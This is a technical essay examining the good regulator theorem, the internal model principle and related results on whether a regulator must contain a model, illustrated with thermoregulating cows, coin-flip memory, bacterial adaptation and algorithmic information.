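Their claim follows from the law of requisite variety. An error-controlled regulator gets information about disturbances only through the outcome. If the outcome never varied, the regulator's responses would carry no information about the disturbances, so I(D;R) would be 0. But then, unless the surroundings absorbed the disturbances, the outcome would have at least as much entropy as the disturbances, so it would vary. A cause-controlled regulator avoids this contradiction, but it still needs enough capacity to carry the information from the disturbance to the response.

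How much error remains depends on whether the disturbances follow a pattern. Suppose the wind changes unpredictably every hour. A cow with only the brain centre might always restore its temperature before the next change, but the initial drop would still have 3 bits of variation each time. If each wind lasts ten hours, the cow can learn from the first drop how much heat to make for the other nine. Conant described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit such constraints in the sequence of disturbances. Even integral control, a form of feedback that removes constant errors, needs an initial error to respond to.

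Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". This seems too harsh, since cause control works only for causes that the regulator can detect. If the cow drinks a lot of icy water, its skin doesn't sense the cold, but the centre in its brain can still respond to the cooler blood. Errors also sometimes do little harm. Ashby's telephone exchange finds a free line by trying one after another, and a busy line delays it only for a moment. Errors are more serious for a mouse that can detect a cat only by being bitten.

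A regulator that remembers past disturbances may be able to act before the next one arrives. Suppose calm and windy days strictly alternate. A cow that knows only how often each occurs faces 1 bit of uncertainty a day, while one that remembers yesterday's weather faces none and can warm itself before the wind starts. In *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (2016), Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield study this kind of advantage, asking what range of past contexts an agent must recognise in its environment to gain a thermodynamic benefit.

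Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reinterprets Conant and Ashby's work using information theory, chaos theory and computational mechanics. Computational mechanics measures how much of a process's past an observer must remember to predict its future as well as possible. On this approach, a regulator's needs depend on both the number of disturbances and their structure over time.

Bar-Yam's "law of requisite complexity" requires an efficient active controller to be at least as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't imply this, despite the similar names. A thermostat is much simpler than a house, and it only needs to make the distinctions required to keep the temperature within bounds.

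Ashby's inequality requires only a statistical dependence between disturbances and responses. A nerve running straight from the skin to a muscle could provide this without anything we would ordinarily call a model of the weather or the cow's body. Requiring information is therefore a weaker condition than requiring a model, and Conant and Ashby tried to establish the stronger condition with their 1970 theorem.

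## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves that a certain kind of ideal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system it regulates. This is narrower than what they presented it as proving, which is that regulation requires making a model.

The proof involves three variables: an event S in the regulated system, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z. Each event occurs with a fixed probability, and the mapping ψ assigns one outcome to each pair of response and event. The designer controls only p(R|S), the probability of each response given each event. A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) gives a lower entropy H(Z).

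The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has R = h(S), where the mapping h assigns one response to each event. "Simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome.

### The proof

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that, under an optimal regulator, each event in S leads to only one outcome. Suppose an event s sometimes leads to z₁ and sometimes to z₂, because the regulator sometimes responds with r₁ and sometimes with r₂. Using r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less would move some probability from z₂ to z₁, and the reverse change would move some from z₁ to z₂. At least one of these changes makes the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.

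Making two probabilities more unequal, while keeping their sum fixed, lowers the entropy. If a is at least as large as b, and a small amount δ moves from b to a, the entropy changes with δ at a rate of log₂((b − δ)/(a + δ)), which is negative because b − δ is smaller than a + δ. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 1.49 bits. Moving 0.1 from the last outcome to the second gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to about 1.36 bits.

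The lemma still allows the regulator to choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. The last step of the proof removes this randomness by picking, for each event, one of the responses the regulator uses and giving it probability 1. The outcomes don't change, so the regulator is still optimal, and its response is now a function of S.

Conant and Ashby simplified the proof by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The proof doesn't depend on this, since we can apply the lemma to each optimal regulator separately.

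Alfred Harwood, who writes about agent foundations, illustrated the theorem with three events, three responses and three outcomes. The following table is a version of his example:

| Response | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | z₃ | z₂ |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | z₂ |
| r₃ | z₂ | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose the three events are equally likely. One regulator tosses a coin to choose between r₁ and r₂ when s₁ occurs, and always responds to s₂ with r₂ and to s₃ with r₃. The outcome is z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, so its entropy is about 0.65 bits. The proof of the lemma shows that the regulator can be improved by always responding to s₁ with r₁, because r₁ leads to the outcome that is already more common. The outcome is then always z₁, and the entropy is 0.

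Another regulator also responds to s₁ with r₁ and to s₃ with r₃, but tosses a coin to choose between r₂ and r₃ when s₂ occurs. The entropy of the outcomes is still 0, because both responses to s₂ give z₁. This regulator is optimal but not simplest. It would become simplest if it always responded to s₂ with r₂, or always with r₃.

The theorem helps a designer by narrowing the search. There are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to responses, but only 27 mappings from three events to three responses. In this table, two of the 27 reduce the entropy to 0.

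### A model in name only

The obvious objection is that a function of S needn't be a model of S. Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that shows only which stations connect, and found no natural point at which models ended and other things began. They acknowledged that an author could make almost any claim of this kind true by adjusting the definitions. They chose to count a regulator as a model if its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

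This definition includes mappings that discard everything about the system. Suppose a cow can stay in a field, with or without making one extra unit of heat, or stand in a barn where no wind reaches it. Its temperature changes as follows:

| Response | Wind 0 | Wind 1 | Wind 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field, no extra heat | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Field, one extra unit | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Barn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cow that always stands in the barn keeps a constant temperature, so H(Z) is 0. Its response is a constant function of the wind, so the cow is a model of the wind by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though someone watching it would learn nothing about the weather. Harwood didn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model.

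A different cow stays in the field and makes no extra heat in wind 0, makes one unit of extra heat in wind 1, and goes into the barn in wind 2. Its temperature is also constant, and it never acts at random. Both cows are therefore among the "simplest" optimal regulators, although most people would call the cow that never leaves the barn simpler. The theorem's notion of simplicity doesn't distinguish a regulator that tracks the wind from one that ignores it.

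A blog post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), attributes the problem to the word "isomorphic", which Conant and Ashby used in their abstract. A mathematical isomorphism preserves structure and is reversible, so we could recover the system from the regulator. Conant and Ashby's definition requires a mapping in only one direction, so a constant response counts as "isomorphic" to any system.

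In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects to a case at the other extreme, where the regulator receives S as its input and copies it. The copy counts as a model however complicated S is, even though a regulator that already has S doesn't need to work anything out.

The theorem does imply something closer to a model if we add two conditions. The first, from the proof of Ashby's law of requisite variety, is that for any fixed response, different events lead to different outcomes. The second is that the regulator holds the outcome perfectly constant. No two events can then share a response, because they would lead to different outcomes. So we could work out the event from the response, just as we could work out the wind from a cow's heat production if the two matched exactly. But the response is still only a code for the present state of the system. It doesn't contain information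 about how one wind tends to follow another, or what would have happened if the cow had done something else.

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the paper because it used basic notation in unusual ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He offered a guess at the theorem's core, and doubted that the paper had proved the claim in its title. In their later accounts, Wentworth and Harwood agree that the core is the result about functions. That result is correct, but it is much weaker than the claim in the title.

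### What the regulator can see

Wentworth also noticed that Conant and Ashby changed the problem between the description and the proof. They described a regulator that gets its information from the disturbance, D. In the proof, they chose p(R|S), which assumes that the regulator can respond separately to every state of S.

The difference matters when the regulator's senses are poor. If four winds are equally likely, the cow whose nerves distinguish only weak from strong is left with 1 bit of variation, while a cow that sensed the exact heat loss could have none. The theorem applies to the second cow, but it doesn't establish whether the first cow's responses must have any particular form.

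One repair is to assume that the regulator's input contains enough information to determine S exactly. Wentworth thinks this is probably what Conant and Ashby intended, and the proof then works for a regulator that never receives S directly. The conclusion is that the regulator behaves just like one that first reconstructs S and then uses only that to choose its response. It needn't carry out the reconstruction itself. (Wentworth's more ambitious repair, which does concern what a regulator stores, adds a limited memory and a later choice of tasks.)

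If the input leaves some uncertainty, the natural replacement for S is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each state given the regulator's input. Wentworth showed that a regulator that maximises expected utility can base its response on the posterior alone, but he wasn't sure that the same was true for minimum entropy. The best response to each input can be found separately when maximising utility, but when minimising entropy it depends on the responses to other inputs, because entropy is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes.

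Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extended the theorem to regulators that minimise entropy with imperfect knowledge, and to outcomes that S and R determine only probabilistically.

We can see why this should work by imagining a cow with two nerve signals, a tingle and an ache, either of which leaves a 70 per cent chance of wind 2 and a 30 per cent chance of wind 3. If the cow responds differently to the two signals, it gets the same distribution of temperatures as a cow that can't tell them apart and chooses between the two responses at random. Choosing at random never lowers the entropy, so the cow loses nothing by treating the signals alike. The original proof's requirement of perfect information is therefore a weakness that later work has largely removed, although "model" still means only a function.

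Error-controlled regulators, such as thermostats, raise a further problem because they measure the outcome. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem applied equally to these regulators, but Richard Kennaway disagreed in a comment on Harwood's explanation of the theorem. A room thermostat senses only the room's temperature, so its causal diagram has no arrow from S to R.

Harwood replied with the standard remedy for loops, which is to draw each variable once for each moment. Kennaway objected that time in such a system is continuous. Even if we accept separate moments, the thermostat responds to an earlier temperature and still can't sense the current weather. Redrawing the diagram therefore removes the loop but doesn't supply what the original proof needs.

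### "Every" and "good"

Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their theorem covers only the simplest optimal ones. They admitted that some optimal regulators are not models but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex, which seems fair in the coin-tossing example.

The theorem's classification is less obviously fair when the regulator responds to the disturbance itself. Suppose a cold wind and a cold rain each remove two units of heat. A cow makes two extra units in the wind but shelters in the barn when it rains, and both responses keep its temperature steady. The cow never acts at random, and sheltering may also keep its coat dry. But its response isn't a function of the heat loss, because the same loss leads to different responses. The theorem groups this cow with the coin-tossers because its behaviour looks random given S alone.

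This case also counts against the claim in *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* that the word "simplest" is unnecessary because the result holds for all optimal regulators. The result holds for all of them only if each event in S has a single best response, or if different disturbances always produce different events in S.

The word "good" is more of a problem than "every", because Conant and Ashby's first standard, the good set, can conflict with the entropy standard they used for the theorem. Suppose a cow can survive a change of one degree, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to make exactly as much heat as the wind removes or one unit more. Its temperature changes by 0 or +1, so it always survives. The cow is a good regulator by the first standard but not optimal by the second, and its response isn't a function of S.

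Low entropy can also mean a reliably bad outcome, as it does for the carcass in the cold store. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing leaves them predictably filthy. The second may achieve lower entropy and so count as the better regulator. Another commenter defended the paper, saying that "good" there means good at keeping the outcome regular, as Conant and Ashby stated openly.

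That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves a gap between the theorem and survival. For example, the cow could face three kinds of weather. Whatever it does, its temperature stays normal in calm air and falls by one degree in a gale. In a breeze, its temperature stays normal if it shivers and falls by one degree if it doesn't.

| Calm | Breeze | Gale | Entropy if it shivers in a breeze | Entropy if it doesn't |
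|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |

In the first climate, the optimal cow shivers in a breeze. In the second, it lets itself get cold, because being cold is more common there and one more cold day makes its temperature more predictable. Conant and Ashby pointed out that the best mapping h changes when the probabilities of S change, and took this to show that the regulator must be a model that varies with time. In this example, the mapping changes for a reason unrelated to the cow's health.

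### Turning utility into entropy

We could avoid the bad outcomes by maximising expected utility instead. A version of the theorem then follows almost immediately. If the number of responses is finite, then for each event in S at least one response leads to the outcome with the highest utility, and a regulator that always gives that response is optimal.

Wentworth defended entropy by arguing that we can choose which variable's entropy to minimise. If utility has an upper limit, we can subtract a constant so that it is never positive, without changing which policy is best. We then define a new outcome as a series of coin tosses whose total entropy in bits equals minus the utility. An outcome with utility −3 produces three fair tosses, and a biased coin supplies any fraction of a bit. Worse outcomes produce more tosses, so a regulator that keeps the entropy of the tosses low should also keep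 the utility high.

As first stated, this doesn't quite work. Suppose normal temperature has utility 0 and mild cold has utility −1. One policy makes the cow mildly cold every time, which gives one toss and 1 bit of entropy. A second policy leaves it normal half the time and mildly cold the other half, which raises the expected utility from −1 to −0.5. But the second policy produces no toss with probability 1/2, and heads or tails with probability 1/4 each. That distribution has 1.5 bits of entropy, so minimising entropy would select the first policy, even though it is worse.

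The extra entropy comes from the uncertainty about which temperature the cow will have. Another commenter corrected for this by adding the logarithm of the outcome's probability to the number of bits, plus a constant that keeps the result from going negative. With a constant of 1, mild cold produces two bits of tosses under the first policy, where its probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Under the second policy, its probability is 1/2 and the logarithm is −1, so it produces one bit. The total entropy is now 2 bits under the first policy and 1.5 bits under the second, so the better policy has the lower entropy.

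With the correction, the same temperature produces a different number of tosses depending on the policy, but the theorem requires the relation between responses and outcomes to be fixed in advance. For any given constant, a policy that makes some outcome rare enough would also require a negative number of tosses. And because the tosses are random, Z is no longer a function of R and S. Wentworth agreed that the original proof doesn't cover his construction. The construction shows that entropy is a more flexible standard than it looks, but it doesn't make the 1970 theorem a theorem about good outcomes.

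### The claims about the brain

Conant and Ashby hoped to found a "theoretical neurology". They compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did must be right, but engineers had since learned enough about pumps to work out what a heart should do and measure how well it did it. Conant and Ashby wanted a theory of regulation that neurophysiologists could use in the same way to work out what a brain must do. They concluded that the brain must model its environment, and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming such models.

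The comparison with the heart is fairly sound. If we know the probabilities of the events, the available responses and their effects, we can calculate the lowest possible entropy and compare it with what an animal achieves. The cow that can tell only weak winds from strong ones leaves 1 bit of variation where 0 is possible, and the difference measures how much its poor senses limit its regulation. But this calculation needs only the definition of an optimal regulator, so it would be just as useful if no regulator were a model of anything.

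The conclusion about modelling has much less support. The theorem describes a pattern of responses, and many different brain mechanisms could produce the same pattern. It also applies only to optimal regulators, and real brains presumably aren't optimal. Conant and Ashby proved nothing about nearly optimal regulators, so we can't infer that a brain that regulates fairly well contains a fairly good model, even in their weak sense of the word.

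The claim about learning goes even further beyond the proof, which compares finished regulators and doesn't describe how they arose. If natural selection had wired an animal's reflexes so that each event always triggered the best response, the animal would satisfy the theorem at birth and never have to learn anything.

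## When must a regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby's theorem describes only how a regulator responds, so it doesn't settle what is inside the regulator. Later authors reached stronger conclusions by also requiring the regulator to remember something for later, or to remove an error completely and keep doing so when the system around it changes.

### A memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth's repair has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a regulator maximising expected utility can base its response on the posterior distribution of S alone. Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that this result concerns only how outputs depend on inputs. A lookup table with a response for every possible input would satisfy it without calculating any probabilities.

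The strong form, also in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, does concern what the regulator stores. The regulator first receives some data, X, and keeps a record of it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task. X is no longer available by then, so the regulator responds using only M and Y. How well it does depends on S, Y and the response, but not directly on X.

Wentworth assumes that the regulator achieves the highest possible expected utility and that M holds as little information as this allows. The tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two values of X lead to different posteriors for S, the best responses differ on at least one task. To keep the proof short, he also assumes that there is only one best way to respond. He concludes that two values of X produce the same M exactly when they lead to the same posterior for S.

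1. Once M is fixed, the response depends only on Y. So M determines a whole strategy, meaning a response for every possible task.
2. Two values of X with the same posterior for S pose the same problem on every task, so they have the same best strategy.
3. Two values of X with different posteriors call for different responses on at least one task, so they have different best strategies.
4. One memory can't produce two strategies. Values of X with different posteriors must therefore leave different memories.
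5. A memory that separated values of X with the same posterior would hold information that never improves a response, so the smallest adequate memory doesn't separate them.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Ann watches ten flips. Later, a friend will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if the next flip is heads, at a price she can't predict. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, but after k heads in any order, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/12, so she only needs to remember the number of heads.

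She can't remember less than the number of heads. The ticket is worth about 58 pence to her after six heads and about 67 pence after seven. If the price turns out to be 60 pence, she should buy after seven heads and refuse after six, so she has to remember which occurred. Each of the other pairs of neighbouring counts also has a possible price between its two values, so she has to distinguish those too. The smallest adequate memory therefore has 11 possible values, which takes at most 3.46 bits, compared with 10 bits for the full sequence.

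How much Ann must remember depends heavily on the variety of tasks. If the friend always charged 50 pence, she would need only one bit, recording whether there were more heads than tails. A wider range of tickets can require more memory if the number of flips varies. Someone who has seen no flips and someone who has seen one head and one tail both give heads a probability of 1/2, so tickets on the next flip wouldn't require them to remember different things. But the probability that the next two flips are both heads is 1/3 for the first person and 0.3 for the second, so a ticket on that event priced at 32 pence would be worth buying only for the first.

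The memory needn't look like a probability distribution. Ann could write down the number of tails, or use eleven coloured beads. "Equivalent" means only that the beads and the posteriors match one to one, so someone who knew the code could recover the probabilities. Still, the word "model" fits Ann's memory much better than it fits the cow that always stands in the barn.

The requirement that memory be as small as possible matters less than it seems, because the first four steps of the proof work without it. The variety of tasks still forces the memory to determine the posterior. Without the size requirement, though, the memory could also contain any other information, so a complete recording of the ten flips would qualify.

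The assumption of optimality matters more. If every price from 0 to 100 pence is equally likely, and Ann remembers seven heads as six, she makes a mistake only when the price is between 58 and 67 pence. Her average loss across all prices is about a third of a penny. A nearly optimal regulator could therefore have a noticeably coarser memory than the theorem requires of an optimal one.

The coin is also an unusually convenient example. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything relevant a sufficient statistic. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem implies, roughly, that only a restricted class of distributions has a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as data accumulate. For other distributions, the smallest adequate memory may be almost as large as the data.

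One commenter on Wentworth's post inferred that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The training data would be X, the network's weights M, and each new input Y. The theorem supports this natural reading only loosely, because training guarantees neither the best possible responses nor the smallest memory.

### The same result for entropy

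Both of Wentworth's forms concern expected utility. Harwood's proof extends the weak form to entropy by changing the response to one input at a time.

Suppose a regulator responds to some input with r₁ with probability q, and with r₂ otherwise. Let A be the distribution of outcomes, over all inputs, if it always gave r₁ to this input, and B the distribution if it always gave r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of A and B in the proportions q and 1 − q. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of this mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of A and B, and higher if A and B differ. Always giving whichever response yields the lower entropy is therefore at least as good as choosing at random, and strictly better unless A and B are the same.

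For example, suppose a cow gets a faint chill on most days. If it always shivers at the chill, its temperature is normal on 80 per cent of all days and low on the rest. If it never shivers, the percentages are reversed. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it shivers with a probability of one half each time, its temperature is normal on half of all days, and the entropy is 1 bit.

The responses to other inputs are already part of A and B, so the dependence between responses that worried Wentworth doesn't affect the argument. The same reasoning applies to two inputs with the same posterior, like the cow's tingle and ache, so Harwood's result settles the weak form for entropy. His result doesn't involve a memory, so it leaves open whether a regulator that minimises entropy must store the posterior.

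Harwood's set-up also leaves out time, as a reader complained. In reply, Harwood recommended the internal model principle, a result from control theory that applies to systems that run continuously.

### Opposing a disturbance when no error is left

Let x be the difference between a cow's temperature and its normal value, u the correction made by its regulator, and d a disturbance:

dx/dt = −x + u + d

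The first term means that a deviation fades by itself. If d stays at 1 and there is no correction, x settles at 1. In proportional control, the regulator makes a correction proportional to the present error. If u = −9x, the system comes to rest when −10x + 1 = 0, so an error of 0.1 remains. If u = −99x, an error of 0.01 remains. Proportional control cannot remove the error entirely, because without an error there would be no correction to oppose the disturbance.

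Integral control adds a variable v that accumulates past errors. Let dv/dt = −9x and u = −9x + v. v keeps changing while the error x is nonzero, so the system can come to rest only when x = 0 and v = −d = −1. If both variables start at 0, the error rises to about 0.08, then falls below 0.001 by time 5. If the disturbance later changes to 3, v moves to −3.

An error-controlled regulator can keep working after the error has gone because its integrator retains information about the disturbance from earlier errors.

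If x stays at exactly zero, the equation requires u = −d at every moment. The regulator receives only x, which is now zero, so it must be able to produce −d with no input. It must therefore contain something that generates signals of the same kind as the disturbance.

Control theorists call the source of the disturbance the exosystem. For a constant disturbance, the exosystem is a variable that doesn't change, dw/dt = 0, and an integrator with no input has the same equation. For an oscillation of frequency ω, the exosystem follows dw₁/dt = w₂ and dw₂/dt = −ω²w₁, and the regulator needs an oscillator of the same frequency. For frequency 1, we can keep u = −9x + v and set dv/dt = −9x − w and dw/dt = v. When x is zero, the regulator's variables v and w keep oscillating.

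The table gives the size of the error that remains after a long time if the disturbance has size 1:

| Regulator | Constant disturbance | Oscillation of frequency 1 | Oscillation of frequency 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional control | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Proportional control and integrator | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Proportional control and oscillator of frequency 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |

Each addition removes only the disturbance it can generate. The regulator would need both the integrator and the oscillator to remove both a constant disturbance and an oscillation of frequency 1.

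The regulator copies the source of the disturbance, not the system it regulates, which control theory calls the plant. Here the plant is the cow's body. Suppose the cow's muscles weaken, so that each unit of correction has only 0.8 of its usual effect. The integrator then settles at −1.25 instead of −1, and the error still disappears. A regulator that had learned to apply a fixed correction of −1 would now leave an error of 0.2. The regulator's design must reflect some facts about the plant, since a correction with the wrong sign would make the error grow, but the regulator needn't contain a copy of the plant.

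### Why the principle needs a further condition

According to Wonham (2018), designers at first achieved perfect tracking by adding components specific to the signals they wanted to track. From the 1970s, researchers showed that error feedback and an internal model are both necessary, and together sufficient, for robust perfect regulation of a linear system. The best-known theorem is by Bruce Francis and Wonham, who call regulation "robust" if the same controller still removes the error when the plant changes.

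Some condition like this is unavoidable. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives the obvious counterexample, a system whose output is zero whatever the input. It regulates perfectly but contains no generator of anything. The cow in a perfectly windproof barn is such a system. If we make the barn draughty, the cow's temperature varies and nothing in its behaviour corrects for this, so it fails the robustness test.

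Instead of robustness, Sontag requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input before returning to zero. Under some technical assumptions, the system must then contain a part that receives only the output and can generate every disturbance in the relevant class. The system doesn't have to be divided into plant and controller in advance, which is useful when analyzing a cell. For linear systems, the proof uses the fact that a feedback loop blocks exactly those signals that its feedback path can sustain by itself.

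This is why Sontag describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems. Each theorem's requirements and its definition of "internal model" depend on the technical conditions.

### How a bacterium resets its senses

*E. coli* finds food by comparing the nutrient concentration now with the concentration a moment ago as it swims. When the concentration rises, the activity of the enzymes that control its motors changes. The activity then returns to its earlier level even if the concentration stays high, so the bacterium can detect the next change. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained this return as integral control in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*.

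The memory is chemical. Enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, at rates that depend on how active the receptors are, so methylation keeps changing until the activity is back to normal. Sontag analyzes a model with two variables, the concentrations of receptors that have and haven't bound the nutrient. Their sum, B, is an integrator, although neither variable is one alone. It satisfies dB/dt = y, where y is the departure from normal activity, so B accumulates past errors just as v does for the cow.

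Some experimental evidence supports this role of methylation. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* predicts that bacteria with more CheR, an enzyme that adds methyl groups, will return to normal activity faster, and reports that earlier experiments show this trend. It also argues that the bacterium's ability to respond to rates of change depends on methylation and not on the details of the rest of the pathway. Francis and Wonham's theorem concerns this kind of robustness.

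The resulting "model" is very small. Methylation stores what the bacterium needs to cancel a steady background concentration. It doesn't represent where the food is, how the food spreads through the water, or what the bacterium's movements will do.

Inferring an integrator from adaptation also requires the adaptation to be exact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. Suppose the cow's integrator leaks a tenth of its contents per unit of time, so that dv/dt = −9x − 0.1v. The remaining error is then 0.01, the same as with a strong reflex that has no memory, u = −99x. A biologist therefore can't tell from a small final error which mechanism produced it.

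Engineers have a similar problem. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes an exact copy of the exosystem as unrealistic and examines how far a regulator can depart from one. In the table above, an oscillator that is 10 per cent too slow still removes most of the error, so an approximate copy can be useful. Another option is an adaptive regulator, which stores the unknown frequency as one more constant and adjusts it.

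### A Bayesian reading

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) formally connects an integrator and a posterior distribution, which seem to be models in quite different senses. It uses systems that move from state to state in steps.

Suppose the weather repeats a four-day cycle: calm and dry, windy and dry, calm and wet, windy and wet. Only the wind affects a cow's temperature. The cow's regulator keeps her temperature normal by resting on calm days and making heat on windy ones. We can map the two calm days to "rest" and the two windy days to "heat". Mapping today's weather to a regulator state and then running the regulator for a day gives the same state as running the weather for a day and then mapping it. Baltieri and colleagues consider the smaller system a model of the larger one when a map like this preserves the dynamics and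 uses every state of the smaller system.

They separate the principle into four assumptions:

1. The environment runs by itself and affects the plant, while the plant and the controller affect each other.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once it has settled there, the controller runs without responding to the plant.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

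The first three imply that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth is needed to conclude that the controller models the environment alone, but Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to justify in general. It holds for the integrator because, once the system has settled, each value of d occurs with x = 0 and v = −d.

The third assumption makes sense for a controller that responds only to errors, since no errors are left. But it fails if unpredictable gusts keep changing the temperature within an acceptable range. The controller then has to keep reacting to hold the temperature in that range, so this version of the principle no longer applies to it, and probably doesn't apply to most animals for the same reason.

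The Bayesian interpretation uses the map in reverse, going from each regulator state to the set of days that map to it. The state "rest" corresponds to the set of calm days, so we can interpret it as the belief that today is calm and may be dry or wet. When the regulator switches to "heat", the belief changes to "windy, and dry or wet". A Bayesian filter predicts how a hidden state will change and corrects the prediction when new observations arrive. The regulator meets the formal definition of a Bayesian filter, although its beliefs only specify which states are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

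As Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge, this filter is very limited. The settled controller doesn't respond to its inputs, so observations never correct its beliefs. The cow's regulator only changes in step with the weather, whereas in Ann's case the data determine the posterior. Baltieri and colleagues also stress that the map is part of an outside description of the two systems, not a mechanism inside the controller.

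*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition of an internal model is far too permissive and covers systems that don't use one. The abstract version of the principle is open to this objection. *The Internal Model Principle*, a blog post about Wonham's later work, presents it as the result that if two systems evolve together and one of them runs autonomously, they match one to one at some level of detail. That version counts two states of the world as different only if the controller eventually behaves differently in them, so the cow's dry and wet days would count as the same state.

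Two identical clocks that show the same time illustrate the problem. If we call the states in which they agree "good", one clock counts as a controller that models the pair, even if the clocks aren't connected. The second assumption of Baltieri and colleagues excludes this case, since unconnected clocks that start an hour apart never agree. It doesn't exclude the cow in the barn. The cow's regulator has a single state, "stay in the barn", and we can map any system onto a single state.

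Thobani's objection therefore seems right about the abstract version. It is weaker against Francis and Wonham's original theorem, because robustness rules out the barn and the regulator has to generate the disturbance. But a generator of constant disturbances is still only a variable that holds a number. Whether that counts as an internal model depends on how much we expect a model to do.

### Models as shared program length

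In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures the relation between a regulator and its world without assuming linear equations, perfect regulation or any probability distribution over disturbances. In this setup, the world W and the regulator R are deterministic computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps.

The central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a thousand coin tosses usually has a complexity of about a thousand bits, because the shortest way to specify it is to list the tosses.

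Let x be the record of the world's output when the regulator is on, and y the record when it is off. The gap between them is Δ = K(y) − K(x), and R counts as a good regulator if Δ is positive. The information that W and R share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both. (This M is unrelated to Wentworth's memory.) If the world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the regulator takes 200, and the two together take 1,050, then they share 150 bits. Someone who already had the regulator's program could describe the world in about 850 bits. For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world in this way. The regulator needn't reproduce the world's behaviour.

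The theorem concerns the probability that a particular pair produced the record. Before seeing any record, we give each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. The theorem is that, for some constant C,

P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^−Δ

for any pair whose complexity with the regulator off is K(y). The proof has four steps:

1. Given x, a pair that produces it has a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)), so longer pairs are less likely.
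2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. The world's program produces y when the regulator is off, so K(W) can't be much smaller than K(y).
4. Substituting these gives a bound of about 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)). Since K(R) isn't negative, removing it can only make the bound larger, which gives the theorem.

Ruffini concludes that the probability of a regulator-world pair halves with each bit by which their shared information falls short of Δ, so a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares a lot of information with its world. The inequality is correct, but this conclusion doesn't seem to follow from it.

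In the example of the cow in the barn, suppose "off" means standing in the field, where irregular winds produce a temperature record of 1,000 bits, and "on" means standing in the barn, where the temperature is constant. The gap is close to 1,000 bits. But the program "stay in the barn" is only a few bits long, and a regulator can't share more information than it contains.

The theorem gives this pair a tiny probability, but every other pair that fits both records is also very improbable, because any world that can produce the field record takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The bound appears to favour pairs with more shared information only because the last step drops K(R), which is always at least about as large as M(W:R). If we keep K(R), the bound is at most about 2^−Δ, however much information the pair shares. Among the pairs that fit both records, the shortest are the most likely, and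 the cow in the barn is among the shortest.

Ruffini recognises that a simple record alone doesn't prove that the world and the regulator share information, and relies on the comparison with the regulator switched off to show that they do. The barn shows that this comparison isn't enough. Regulation across many different tasks might be better evidence, as it is in Wentworth's theorem, but that would need a separate proof.

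The definition of shared information is still useful because it applies to regulators that the internal model principle leaves out. Ruffini's example is a simple thermostat that switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The temperature keeps cycling within a band, and the thermostat has no integrator, so it doesn't achieve the exact regulation that the principle concerns. It may still share some information with the room, such as the fact that heating raises the temperature, but we would have to show this from the thermostat's design rather than from the size of the gap.

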